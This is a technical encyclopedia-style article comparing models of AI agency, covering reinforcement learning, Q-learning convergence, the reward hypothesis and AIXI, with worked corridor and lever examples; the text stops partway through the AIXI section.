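# Models of agency in artificial intelligence: reinforcement learning, AIXI, Gödel machines, implemented agents and self-improving agents

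## What a model of agency has to specify

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Thermostats, chess programs and language models that edit files and run commands all fit this definition. A model of agency describes such a system precisely enough to reason about it mathematically. It specifies what the agent can observe and do, what it may assume about its surroundings, what it tries to achieve and how much computation it can spend on a decision. Researchers use these models to design agents and to predict how a very capable one would behave before anybody builds it.

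Five models differ enough to be worth comparing. A reinforcement learner starts without knowing its environment and improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical ideal that considers every environment a computer program could simulate when it plans, and gives simpler ones more weight. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its own program once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Implemented agents are physical objects, so their environment can alter or destroy them. The self-improving coding agents of 2025 and 2026 edit their own code, run the result on test tasks and keep the changes that score well.

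### The interaction cycle

Time runs in steps. At each step the agent takes an action, a, and the environment returns an observation, o, and a reward, r, which is a single number. In chess the observation is the board, and the reward could be 1 for a win and 0 at every other moment. The observation and reward together are called a percept, e. The history, h, is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, a₁e₁a₂e₂ and so on. Adding an action to the history gives ha, and adding the percept that follows gives hae.

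Two conditional probabilities fully describe this cycle. The policy, π(a | h), is the probability that the agent takes action a after history h. The environment, ν(e | ha), is the probability that the agent receives percept e if it takes a after h. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) builds the general theory of reinforcement learning on these two probabilities. The probability of any history is their product over all its steps, which for two steps is π(a₁) × ν(e₁ | a₁) × π(a₂ | a₁e₁) × ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂).

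An environment in this sense need not include space, objects or physical laws, so a chess opponent and a stock market both qualify. By convention, μ is the environment the agent is actually in, and ν is any candidate environment.

### Value and the Bellman equation

An agent that maximizes reward needs a way to compare a small reward now with a larger one later, usually a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, and the one after that by γ². With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10; without discounting, the sum would be infinite. Discounting also limits how far ahead it is useful to plan. Kim and Lee measure this limit with an effective horizon, the number of steps after which the remaining weight falls below a chosen threshold. For γ = 0.9, the first 44 steps carry 99% of the weight.

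The value V(π, ν, h) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from now on, for an agent that follows policy π in environment ν after history h. (Kim and Lee also multiply by 1 − γ. This keeps values between 0 and 1 when the rewards are, and it changes no comparison between policies.) Values obey a recursive rule, the Bellman equation: the value of a history is the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the longer history that results. In symbols:

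V(π, ν, h) = Σₐ π(a | h) Σₑ ν(e | ha) [ r + γ V(π, ν, hae) ]

The first sum averages over the actions the policy might take, the second over the percepts the environment might return. Replacing the first average with a maximum gives the best value that any policy can reach:

V∗(ν, h) = maxₐ Σₑ ν(e | ha) [ r + γ V∗(ν, hae) ]

An optimal policy always takes an action that attains this maximum. Such a policy exists if the discount weights have a finite sum, the rewards are bounded, and there are finitely many actions and percepts (*On the Computability of AIXI*, 2015). Several policies can be optimal, since actions can tie.

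Suppose a robot is in a corridor with a west room, a hall and an east room, in that order. It can step west, step east or try to dock. The east room has a charger, and docking there earns a reward of 1. Nothing else earns a reward. With γ = 0.9, a robot in the east room should dock forever, which is worth 10. The hall is one step away, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the west room is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The equation holds at the hall, because stepping east yields 9 and stepping west yields only 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, so the maximum is 9.

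### What the agent can see of the state

That calculation assumed the robot's position was known. If a sensor reports the position, the corridor is a Markov decision process. The current state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future, so a policy can choose actions from the current state alone. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), describe this as the standard assumption in reinforcement learning.

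If the two rooms look identical, so that the sensor reports only "room" or "hall", the corridor becomes a partially observable Markov decision process. The state still determines what can happen next, but the robot does not observe it directly. Memory recovers some of the missing information, because a robot that remembers stepping east out of the hall can work out which room it is in. A robot that starts in a room, with no memory of how it got there, has to keep track of both possibilities, for example by giving each room a probability of one half.

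The robot's best move is to try docking. If it is in the east room, its expected value is 10. If not, it earns nothing, learns that it is in the west room and can expect 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. The average is 8.645, compared with 8.55 for stepping east first. A sensor that told the rooms apart would raise the average to 9.05, so the missing information lowers the robot's expected value by about 0.4. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought techniques for problems of this kind from operations research into artificial intelligence.

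In the most general case, ν(e | ha) can depend on the entire history. For example, if the charger works only when the robot has entered both rooms equally often since it started, no fixed number of recent steps is enough to predict the next percept. Treating the whole history as the state restores the Markov property, but a history never repeats within a run, so this doesn't help an agent that learns by revisiting states.

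General environments can also contain traps. Aslanides and colleagues point out that most algorithms assume an ergodic environment, which means roughly that the agent can always get back to where it was. A trapdoor in the hall floor breaks that assumption, since an agent that explores by trial and error may fall through and have no way back.

### Learning which environment is the real one

An agent that does not know its environment can keep a list of candidates and move its confidence among them as percepts arrive. Each candidate ν starts with a weight w(ν), its prior probability. After each percept, Bayes's rule multiplies the weight by the probability that ν had given to that percept, then rescales so that the weights sum to one again:

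w(ν | hae) = w(ν | h) × ν(e | ha) / ξ(e | ha)

Here ξ(e | ha) is the average of the candidates' predictions, each counted by its candidate's current weight. In the corridor example, suppose the charger's contact fails one time in five. The robot considers the two rooms equally likely, tries to dock and gets no reward. That result has probability 1 under the west-room hypothesis and 0.2 under the east-room hypothesis, so the probability of the east room drops from 1/2 to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 1/6.

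The arithmetic is easy, but the list of candidates can be too long. Aslanides and colleagues ran Bayesian agents on square grids. Each observation consisted of four bits, one for each neighboring tile, indicating whether there was a wall there. No observation identified the tile that dispensed reward. When an agent knew the maze and only had to locate the dispenser, an N × N grid needed N² candidates. Listing every possible 6 × 6 grid with just two kinds of tile would take 2³⁶ candidates, about 70 billion.

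### Computable functions and universal machines

How long the list can get in principle depends on what can be computed. A function is computable if some finite program returns the right answer for every input after finitely many steps. For example, a program can determine whether a number is prime by trying to divide it by every smaller number greater than 1. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for all programs, whether they will ever stop running.

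Turing's proof used an idealized computer, now called a Turing machine, which follows a fixed table of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. A universal Turing machine reads the description of any other Turing machine from its tape and imitates it, as a laptop can emulate an old games console. Any universal machine can imitate any other using an interpreter of fixed size. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that the choice of machine therefore changes the length of the shortest program for a task by at most a constant, but add that the choice may still matter in practice.

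Every computable environment can be listed using a universal machine, because each one is some program for the machine. The machine can also be used to define a prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the construction as running a random program, with bits chosen by coin flips. A particular program n bits long turns up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so environments with short programs get more weight. A prior of this sort, which gives some weight to every computable environment, is called a universal prior.

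### Saying what is best and computing it

The equation for V∗ defines the best action but does not give a procedure for finding it. Similarly, the rule "Play the move with the best outcome under perfect play by both sides" picks out at least one move in every chess position, but nobody has worked out which moves qualify in the opening. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Dewey calls this kind of formula an optimality notion and uses AIXI as his main example. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter likewise describes AIXI, his own model, as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm".

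Faster hardware would not make it possible to implement AIXI exactly. Its formula ranges over the programs of a universal machine, and no method can determine which of them halt, as *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) explains. An actual agent built to the formula would therefore compute forever and never act, as Orseau and Ring point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). The formula can still be useful because a definition of the optimum can bound what any real agent achieves. Genewein and colleagues compare the situation to thermodynamics, which does not directly provide a design for a modern engine.

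### The assumptions that separate the models

The cycle above assumes a boundary between agent and environment that only actions and percepts cross. Orseau and Ring compare this to dualism, the view in the philosophy of mind that mind and body are separate things. A real program, however, is stored in a memory chip that other processes can overwrite. Dewey therefore distinguishes the agent function, a rule that maps histories to actions, from the agent implementation, a physical structure that carries out the rule as long as the environment does not interfere. Even for an ordinary robot, where to draw the boundary is partly a matter of choice. Engineers usually count the motors, and whatever computes the reward, as part of the environment because the learner cannot change them at will.

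Models also differ in the class of environments they allow. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes finite Markov decision processes. AIXI assumes only that the environment follows some computable distribution, according to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's introduction to the model. That class is very large, but AIXI itself is not computable, so, as Genewein and colleagues note, no environment in the class contains an AIXI agent. This matters because many theorems about learning require a grain of truth, meaning that the agent's prior gives some weight to its actual environment.

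A model of agency can assume unlimited computing power, as AIXI does, or treat the limits on computing power as part of the problem. Under Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, which Orseau and Ring take up, the optimal agent is the best program that can run on a particular machine. The program gets a fixed time for each step, say a hundredth of a second, and if it hasn't produced an action by then, a default action is used. Orseau and Ring combine this with a universal prior. Their definition is uncomputable, although the agent that satisfies it is a program that could run.

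A model of agency also has to specify the form of the goal. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, quoted in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. The main alternative is a utility function, which assigns a value to whole histories and includes total reward as a special case. A utility function can directly express a goal that depends on the whole history, such as "inspect both rooms, then dock", whereas a reward signal needs something in the environment to keep track of the inspections. Under certain axioms, a sum of rewards can represent an agent's preferences, but *Value Under Ignorance* notes that these results typically rest on Markov assumptions, which general environments need not satisfy.

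Finally, a model has to specify whether the agent can change itself. In the basic cycle, the agent learns because its policy takes the growing history as input, but the policy itself never changes. Orseau and Ring remove this restriction by having each step produce both an action and the policy to use next. A Bellman equation can then score the choice of the next policy as it would any other decision. The agent still needs a way to find out that score. A Gödel machine relies on a proof, and the self-improving coding agents rely on test results.

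## Reinforcement learning: an agent that learns from reward by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a designer who wants a robot to reach its charger gives it a reward for charging, and the robot learns by trial and error which actions get it there. The designer could instead give it a map of the building and a planning program. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) call learning by trial and error the most general and scalable way to maximize reward, because no designer can foresee everything a long-lived agent will encounter in a complex world.

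The main difficulty is that rewards often come late. A chess player who loses on move 60 may have made the decisive mistake on move 20. Many reinforcement learning methods deal with the delay by learning values, so that the agent can judge a move before the game is over.

### Temporal-difference learning

Suppose an agent follows a fixed policy and has to learn the value of each state. It could finish each run, add up the discounted rewards that followed each state and average these totals over many runs. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton set out in 1988, doesn't wait for the end. After every step, the agent compares its estimate for the state it left, s, with a better-informed figure: the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the state it reached, s′. The gap is the temporal-difference error, δ. The agent then corrects the old estimate by a fraction α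 of the error, the learning rate:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

In the same corridor, the robot earns a reward of 1 for docking in the east room, and γ is 0.9. It always walks east and docks. All its estimates start at 0, and α is 0.5. The first docking raises the east room's estimate to 0.5. The second raises it to 0.975, because the target is now 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45. If somebody then carries the robot back to the hall, its next step east raises the hall's estimate from 0 to about 0.44, although that step earned nothing. The effect of the reward spreads backward in this way, one state at a time, until the estimates approach the true values of 10, 9 and 8.1.

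Learning from estimates can also make better use of scarce data. A robot might pass a junction on ten runs and receive a reward of 1 afterwards on eight of them. Only one of the ten runs reaches the junction from a side passage, and that run ends with no reward. Averaging complete runs gives the side passage a value of 0. Temporal-difference learning, applied repeatedly to the same ten runs, gives it 0.8 (ignoring discounting), because the passage leads to the junction and the junction is worth 0.8. The estimate of 0.8 is more sensible if the Markov property holds, so that the robot's route to the junction has no effect on what happens after it.

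### Q-learning

State values alone do not show which action to take, unless the agent also knows where each action leads. Christopher Watkins removed that requirement in his doctoral thesis of 1989 by giving a value to each pair of state and action. Q∗(s, a) is the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. These are the values for the corridor, if a move into a wall leaves the robot where it is:

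| Position | Step west | Step east | Dock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| West room | 7.29 | 8.1 | 7.29 |
| Hall | 7.29 | 9 | 8.1 |
| East room | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

A robot with this table can do without a map. It finds its row and takes the action with the largest number. To learn the table, it starts with arbitrary entries and, after each action, changes the entry for the state and action it has just tried. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, give the rule:

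Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

Suppose the current entry is 0, the learning rate is 0.5, the discount is 0.9, the reward is 1 and the best entry for the next state is 2. The bracket is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and the new entry is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.4. If the same step keeps repeating, the entry rises to 2.1, then to 2.45, and continues toward 2.8.

The maximum in the bracket lets the robot learn the values of the best policy even while it follows another one, such as wandering at random. The robot does need to explore, because otherwise it can settle on a poor action. Suppose the west room has a weak charger that gives a reward of 0.1. A robot that tries this charger first, and afterwards always takes the action with the highest entry, will dock there forever. Docking there is worth 1 in total, while walking to the east room is worth 8.1. A common remedy is to take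 a random action on a small fraction of steps, say one in ten.

However, exploration can reduce the reward an agent earns during training. In a standard exercise, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Q-learning finds the shortest route, which runs along the edge, but an agent that still acts at random one step in ten keeps falling off. A variant, Sarsa, replaces the maximum in Q-learning's update with the value of the action the agent actually takes next. It learns a longer route away from the edge and earns more reward during training.

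### When Q-learning converges

Watkins and Dayan proved that the entries converge to Q∗ with probability 1 under these conditions:

- The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, and its probabilities never change.
- The rewards are bounded.
- The agent keeps a separate entry for every pair of state and action.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
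- For each pair, the learning rates have an infinite sum, but their squares have a finite sum.

Learning rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy the last condition. Their sum is infinite, which lets the agent overcome any initial error, and the sum of their squares is finite, which lets random noise average out. A constant rate of 0.5 does not satisfy the condition. If the charger's contact fails one time in five, the entry for docking never settles at that rate, because each new result can still shift it by half a unit.

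For the proof, Watkins and Dayan turn the agent's experience into a card game. Each card records the state, action, reward, next state and learning rate for one step. The newest card is on top, and a card with the initial entries is at the bottom. To take action a in state s, the player goes down the deck to the first card that matches both, then flips a coin whose probability of heads is the learning rate on that card. If it lands heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to its next state and continues with only the cards below it. If it lands tails, the player looks further down for another match. If the player reaches the bottom card, they collect the initial entry for s and a, and the game ends.

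The coin reproduces the update rule, which gives weight α to the new experience and 1 − α to all older experience, so the Q-learner's entries are exactly the optimal values of the card game. As the deck grows, the game's probabilities and average rewards approach those of the real environment, so the entries approach Q∗.

Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that requiring endless trials is a strong condition, but they add that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with fewer when outcomes are random. The recorded steps need not follow one another, so a simulator that can restart from any state meets the condition even if the environment contains traps. An agent with a single life meets it only if it can recover from every mistake, which the trapdoor in the hall floor would prevent. The theorem concerns the limit, so it gives no bound on how long the robot will take to perform well.

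The theorem also requires the agent to tell states apart, which excludes a robot that sees only "room" or "hall" and so cannot keep separate entries for the two rooms. It doesn't cover an agent that stores its estimates in a neural network, because it requires a full table. Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly without one. The theorem also assumes that the learner is outside its environment, so nothing in the environment can overwrite the table or the update rule.

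### Models and policy gradients

Q-learning is model-free, meaning the agent never estimates where its actions lead. A model-based agent estimates the transition probabilities and rewards, then plans with them. If somebody moves the charger to the west room, a model-based robot that has found it there and corrected its model can replan for the whole corridor at once, while a Q-learner has to revise its old entries step by step. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a similar test that psychologists use on rats. Experimenters move the water in a maze, and if a rat soon stops going to the old spot, they take this as evidence of a goal rather than a habit.

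Models have a disadvantage too, because early in learning they can be badly wrong, and an agent that plans as if its model were accurate then chooses worse actions. Watkins and Dayan also point out that the two approaches overlap. A Q-learner can store its past steps and learn from them repeatedly. If it does so without limit, it arrives at the same answers as an agent that plans with a model estimated from those steps.

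Policy gradient methods adjust the policy itself. The policy has parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and the agent makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than usual:

θ ← θ + α (G − b) ∇ log π(a | s, θ)

G is the discounted reward that followed the action, b is a baseline such as the average, and the last factor is the direction to move θ to make the action more likely. Suppose a robot docks with probability 1 / (1 + e^−θ) and otherwise waits. When θ = 0, the probability of docking is 0.5. If the robot docks and G is 1, then with b = 0.5 and α = 1 the update raises θ to 0.25 and the probability to 0.56. If G is 0 instead, the probability falls to 0.44. Single results are noisy, so these methods usually need many attempts. But they are convenient when the set of possible actions is enormous, because they don't need a table or a search for its best entry.

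### Which goals a reward can express

All of these methods require someone to have expressed the goal as a reward. According to Sutton's reward hypothesis, this is always possible. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what the hypothesis requires. They describe a goal as preferences over histories and over lotteries that pick a history at random. A reward that depends only on the latest step can represent those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms.

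Four of the axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity rules out cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Independence requires that an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to the same coin flip between B and C. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. These four axioms guarantee a utility function u on histories. If the reward could depend on the entire past, no other axiom would be needed, because the reward for each step could be the change in u.

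The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes the need for that memory. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1. The strength of a preference has a meaning here because lotteries can measure it. A is better than B by as much as C is better than D if a fair coin flip between A and D is exactly as good as one between B and C. Given all five axioms, utility has a familiar recursive form:

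u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

The goal "inspect both rooms, then dock" breaks the fifth axiom. The sequences "inspect the east room, dock" and "inspect the east room, wait" both fail, so the designer is indifferent between them. If "inspect the west room" is added to the start of each, only the sequence that ends with docking succeeds, so the designer prefers it. Multiplying an indifference by γ cannot produce this preference, so a reward for this goal needs a record of the inspected rooms.

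A hard limit on risk is a deeper problem because it breaks independence. Suppose a taxi company wants as much income as possible with a crash probability of at most 1%. Plan A earns $10 without risk, plan B earns $20 with a 2% risk, and plan C leaves the taxi parked. The company prefers A to B, since B exceeds the limit. But a coin flip between B and C has a 1% risk and earns $10 on average, while a coin flip between A and C earns only $5, so the company now prefers the flip involving B. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with such constraints can also break continuity. A designer can subtract a penalty for crashes from the reward, but this trades money against crashes instead of limiting their probability.

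Abel and Ho restate a related theorem from 2021. In any finite Markov environment, there is some division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no reward depending only on the latest step can express. For instance, suppose an agent moves between two states with the same two actions available in each, and the only acceptable policies are the two that choose different actions in the two states. Any reward that makes both of these policies optimal makes both actions optimal in each state, so the two policies that repeat the same action are optimal as well.

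### Whether reward is enough for intelligence

Silver and colleagues hypothesize that perception, language, planning and the other abilities that make up intelligence can all be explained as means of maximizing a single reward in a rich environment. This is a bolder claim than the reward hypothesis, which is about what goals a reward can express.

"Reward Is Enough" gives the example of an agent that earns 1 for every round pebble it collects. To do this well, the agent might need to recognize pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help, invent machinery or found a pebble-collecting company. The paper also cites AlphaZero as practical evidence. In the game of Go, this program's only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames separately and had struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned them all together and found new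 opening sequences.

The pebble example supports the claim that a very good maximizer would have many abilities, but it does not show that an agent could learn them from pebbles alone, since a beginner would receive no reward for the first steps toward founding a company. Silver and colleagues conjecture separately that an agent could learn such abilities from reward. They do not guarantee how much experience this would take, and they accept that somebody could construct environments in which learning fails.

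TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) argues that the hypothesis is too vague to mean much, and that Silver and colleagues repeat it where they should provide specific evidence. This criticism has some merit, because it is easy to find a reward that would explain an ability after the fact. AlphaZero is better evidence, since its designers fixed the reward in advance, but Go is a small world with fully specified rules. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2022) objects to using a single number as the reward. The alternative in this debate is a vector of rewards, which keeps objectives such as safety and speed separate.

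### Three dogmas

Some of the sharpest criticism of reinforcement learning comes from its own researchers. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that the field should become a general science of agents and that three habits hinder this.

Abel and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning focuses on environments at the expense of agents. The field has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but no equally standard model of an agent. Q-learning is just one procedure that an agent might run. Without a general model, they argue, researchers struggle to define the difference between model-based and model-free agents, and the field's basic mathematics doesn't cover questions about the boundary between agent and environment.

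Another habit is to treat learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop. For example, the convergence theorem for Q-learning requires the squares of the learning rates to have a finite sum, so the rates must shrink toward zero and the agent gradually stops responding to new experience. That is ideal in a world that never changes, but a serious handicap if the charger moves after a million steps. Abel and colleagues would rather study agents that keep adapting, but they leave open how to measure progress when there is no optimal policy to compare against.

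"Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning" lists the reward hypothesis as its third dogma, but recommends caution rather than abandoning it. The main concern is completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared. Someone may have no way to rank happiness against justice, which is different from finding them equally good, yet a reward function forces a ranking. This fits with the paper on the five axioms, which Abel also co-wrote, because a designer who writes down a reward accepts all five, including completeness, knowingly or not.

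### From board games to language models

Games suit reinforcement learning because a simulator can restart them any number of times and the score provides the reward. Temporal-difference learning produced a master-level backgammon program in 1994. Twenty years later, deep Q-learning, which replaces Q-learning's table of values with a neural network, reached expert human level on Atari video games, according to Royal Holloway, University of London. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, list Go, chess, poker, Stratego, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Gran Turismo among the later games in which such methods matched or beat people. They concede that these agents did not move from simulators to open-ended problems that lack a precise reward.

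Language models can attempt a wider range of tasks than the game-playing agents could. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It is therefore already a policy, with the text so far as the history and the next token as the action. Developers first train the model to imitate human text. They can then have it attempt many tasks, score the attempts and use a policy gradient to make the tokens in high-scoring attempts more likely.

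The convergence theorems for tabular reinforcement learning don't apply to language models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts just 20 tokens long, so a model will never try more than a tiny fraction of them. Learning to imitate human examples makes up for much of the missing exploration. Suppose a solution takes 50 correct choices in a row, each from ten options. Random choices would succeed about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. A model that has learned from human examples to get each choice right 90% of the time would succeed about once in 200 attempts, which is often enough for it to learn from the reward.

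In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from people, who compare a model's answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Silver and Sutton argue that this limits performance, because raters judge an answer before anyone has seen its consequences, and a model cannot discover a strategy that they fail to appreciate. Automatic checks avoid this problem where they exist. AlphaProof, a mathematics program, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by trial and error with software that checks proofs. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its R1 model had developed problem-solving strategies from incentives, without being explicitly taught how to solve the problems. The Decoder's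 *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* traces AlphaGo and the newer "reasoning" models to the same technology.

These results are good evidence that training on reward can improve a model beyond the examples it learned from, but weaker evidence that reward is enough by itself, since AlphaProof began with human proofs and R1 with a model trained on human text. Silver and Sutton expect agents to eventually learn from far more experience than human data. They want agents to learn over months or years instead of within one conversation, and to learn from what they call grounded rewards, which measure the effects of an action. For example, someone who ate the cake would rate a cake recipe, whereas today's raters would judge the recipe just by reading it.

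No single measurement can represent everything a user wants, so Silver and Sutton propose a second neural network that computes the reward. For the goal "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and step counts, and adjust the combination over time based on the user's satisfaction. They suggest this would also make the agents safer, because people could correct a badly chosen reward before it did much damage. They don't claim this guarantees alignment, and they acknowledge that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods. The remedy also depends on reliable feedback, which is hard to ensure if the agent can influence the user or the sensors that supply it.

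## AIXI: an agent that plans over every computable environment

A Q-learner has to try every action in every state repeatedly, but in a rich environment most states never recur. In 2000 Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, an agent that does not depend on repetition. He assumed only that some computer program generates the environment and that computing time is unlimited. The "XI" in the name is the Greek letter ξ, which stands for the agent's averaged prediction over all such programs. Hutter first described the agent in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, then at book length in *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) is more accessible and adds results from the two decades since.

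Hutter intended AIXI to define the problem that artificial intelligence has to solve. Unlimited computing power would make perfect chess easy, because the rules of chess are complete, but driving a car would still be hard, because nobody can write down everything that might happen on a road. AIXI combines two older theories. Decision theory gives the best action if the agent knows the probabilities that govern its environment. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, published in 1964, predicts sequences whose source is unknown, but its predictor only observes.

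### Solomonoff's prediction

Suppose a predictor has seen the bits 1010101010. One program that fits them prints "10" forever. Another prints "10" five times and then only 0s. Solomonoff's predictor keeps both and gives each a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. If the first program takes 20 bits and the second takes 30, the first has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much weight, so the next bit is almost certainly a 1. Hutter traces the method to Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation consistent with the evidence and to Ockham's razor, the preference for the simplest one.

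The total weight of all programs whose output starts with a string x is Solomonoff's universal prior:

M(x) = Σ_{p : U(p) = x…} 2^−ℓ(p)

Here U is a universal Turing machine, p is a program and ℓ(p) is its length. M(x) is also the probability that U prints something starting with x if coin flips supply its program. The predicted probability of a 1 after x is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. The predictions for 0 and 1 add up to slightly less than one, because some programs print x and then stop, or run forever without printing anything more. Mathematicians call a function with this defect a semimeasure.

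The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million 1s has low complexity, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. M(x) is at least 2^−K(x), because the shortest program contributes that amount to the sum.

Suppose a 100-bit program generates an endless sequence. Each time the predictor gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less, the value of M for the sequence so far at least halves. That value starts at no more than 1 and can never fall below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so this can happen at most 100 times.

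Solomonoff proved a similar result in 1978 for sequences that involve chance. If some program computes the true probability distribution μ, the expected sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities is at most about 0.35 × K(μ). Because this sum is finite, the predictions approach the true probabilities. Hutter also bounded how many more mistakes the universal predictor makes than a predictor that uses μ from the start. If K(μ) is 100 bits and that predictor makes a million mistakes, the universal predictor makes at most about 16,800 more. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* he concludes that, computing time aside, sequence prediction has a universal solution.

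### Environments that respond to actions

A weather forecast does not change the weather, but an agent's actions affect what it sees next. Hutter therefore uses environment programs that take actions as input. Such a program, q, reads the first action, prints the first percept, reads the second action, and so on. It has to print each percept before it reads the next action, so a later action cannot affect an earlier percept. The weighted sum becomes:

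ξ(e₁…e_k | a₁…a_k) = Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…a_k) = e₁…e_k} 2^−ℓ(q)

Each of these programs is deterministic, but together they also cover environments that involve chance, because an environment that flips coins is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic environments, one for each possible series of flips. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes the same kind of sum as an average over a class that includes every computable probability distribution ν, with weight 2^−K(ν). A Bayesian agent uses this mixture when its candidates include every computable environment.

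Solomonoff's convergence theorem carries over to AIXI, but with a limitation that Hutter (2000) acknowledges in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*. The predictions become accurate for the history that actually unfolds, but not necessarily for actions the agent could have taken instead. An agent that never pulls a lever may never learn what the lever does, yet it needs that prediction to decide whether to pull it. Much of the difficulty in proving results about AIXI comes from this limitation.

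### The AIXI equation

AIXI plans to the end of its lifetime, step m. It considers every possible continuation of the history, takes an average wherever the environment moves and a maximum wherever the agent moves. Computer scientists call this procedure expectimax. A chess program searches in much the same way, except that it assumes the opponent's best reply instead of averaging over replies. At step k, AIXI takes the action

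a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} max_{a_{k+1}} Σ_{e_{k+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} [ r_k + … + r_m ] Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…a_m) = e₁…e_m} 2^−ℓ(q)

The symbols have these meanings:

- k is the current step and m is the last step of the agent's life.
- a_i is the action at step i, and e_i is the percept that follows it. Everything before step k has already happened, so those actions and percepts are fixed.
- r_i is the reward contained in e_i, so the bracket holds the total reward from now until the end.
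- U is the universal machine, and U(q, a₁…a_m) = e₁…e_m means that U, running program q on these actions, prints exactly these percepts.
- ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, so 2^−ℓ(q) is its weight.
- Σ_{e_i} adds up the results for all possible percepts at step i, and max_{a_i} keeps the result of the best action.
- arg max returns the best action itself instead of its value.

The maxima and sums alternate because each future choice can depend on the percepts that come before it. The weights don't need to add up to one, since multiplying all of them by the same number leaves the best action unchanged.

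The equation contains no separate learning rule. Programs that fail to reproduce the history drop out of the last sum, and the others keep their weights. AIXI learns this way instead of by visiting the same states repeatedly, as Q-learning must. Hutter had in mind an agent that runs for about four billion steps and exchanges tens of thousands of bits at each one, for instance through a camera and a screen. It would almost never see the same image twice, but a short program that reproduced the first thousand images could also predict the next.

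AIXI is model-based, because it predicts percepts and then plans. Kim and Lee propose a model-free counterpart, AIQI, which uses the same kind of universal induction to predict the agent's future reward directly. This reward is rounded to one of a fixed number of levels.

### A lever and a sure payment

Suppose only two environment programs remain, one 3 bits long and the other 5 bits long. Their weights are 2⁻³ = 1/8 and 2⁻⁵ = 1/32. Dividing each weight by their total, 5/32, gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. At each step the agent can pull a lever or press a button. The lever always gives a reward of 1 in the 3-bit environment and 0 in the 5-bit environment. The button gives a reward of 0.5 in both.

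If one step remains, pulling the lever has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so the agent pulls it. If the lever gives a reward, that rules out the 5-bit program, which predicted none, and raises the probability of the 3-bit program to 1. If the lever gives no reward, only the 5-bit program remains, and the agent presses the button from then on. The full AIXI would not become certain after one pull, because many longer programs would also fit the result, such as one in which the lever starts giving a reward on the second pull.

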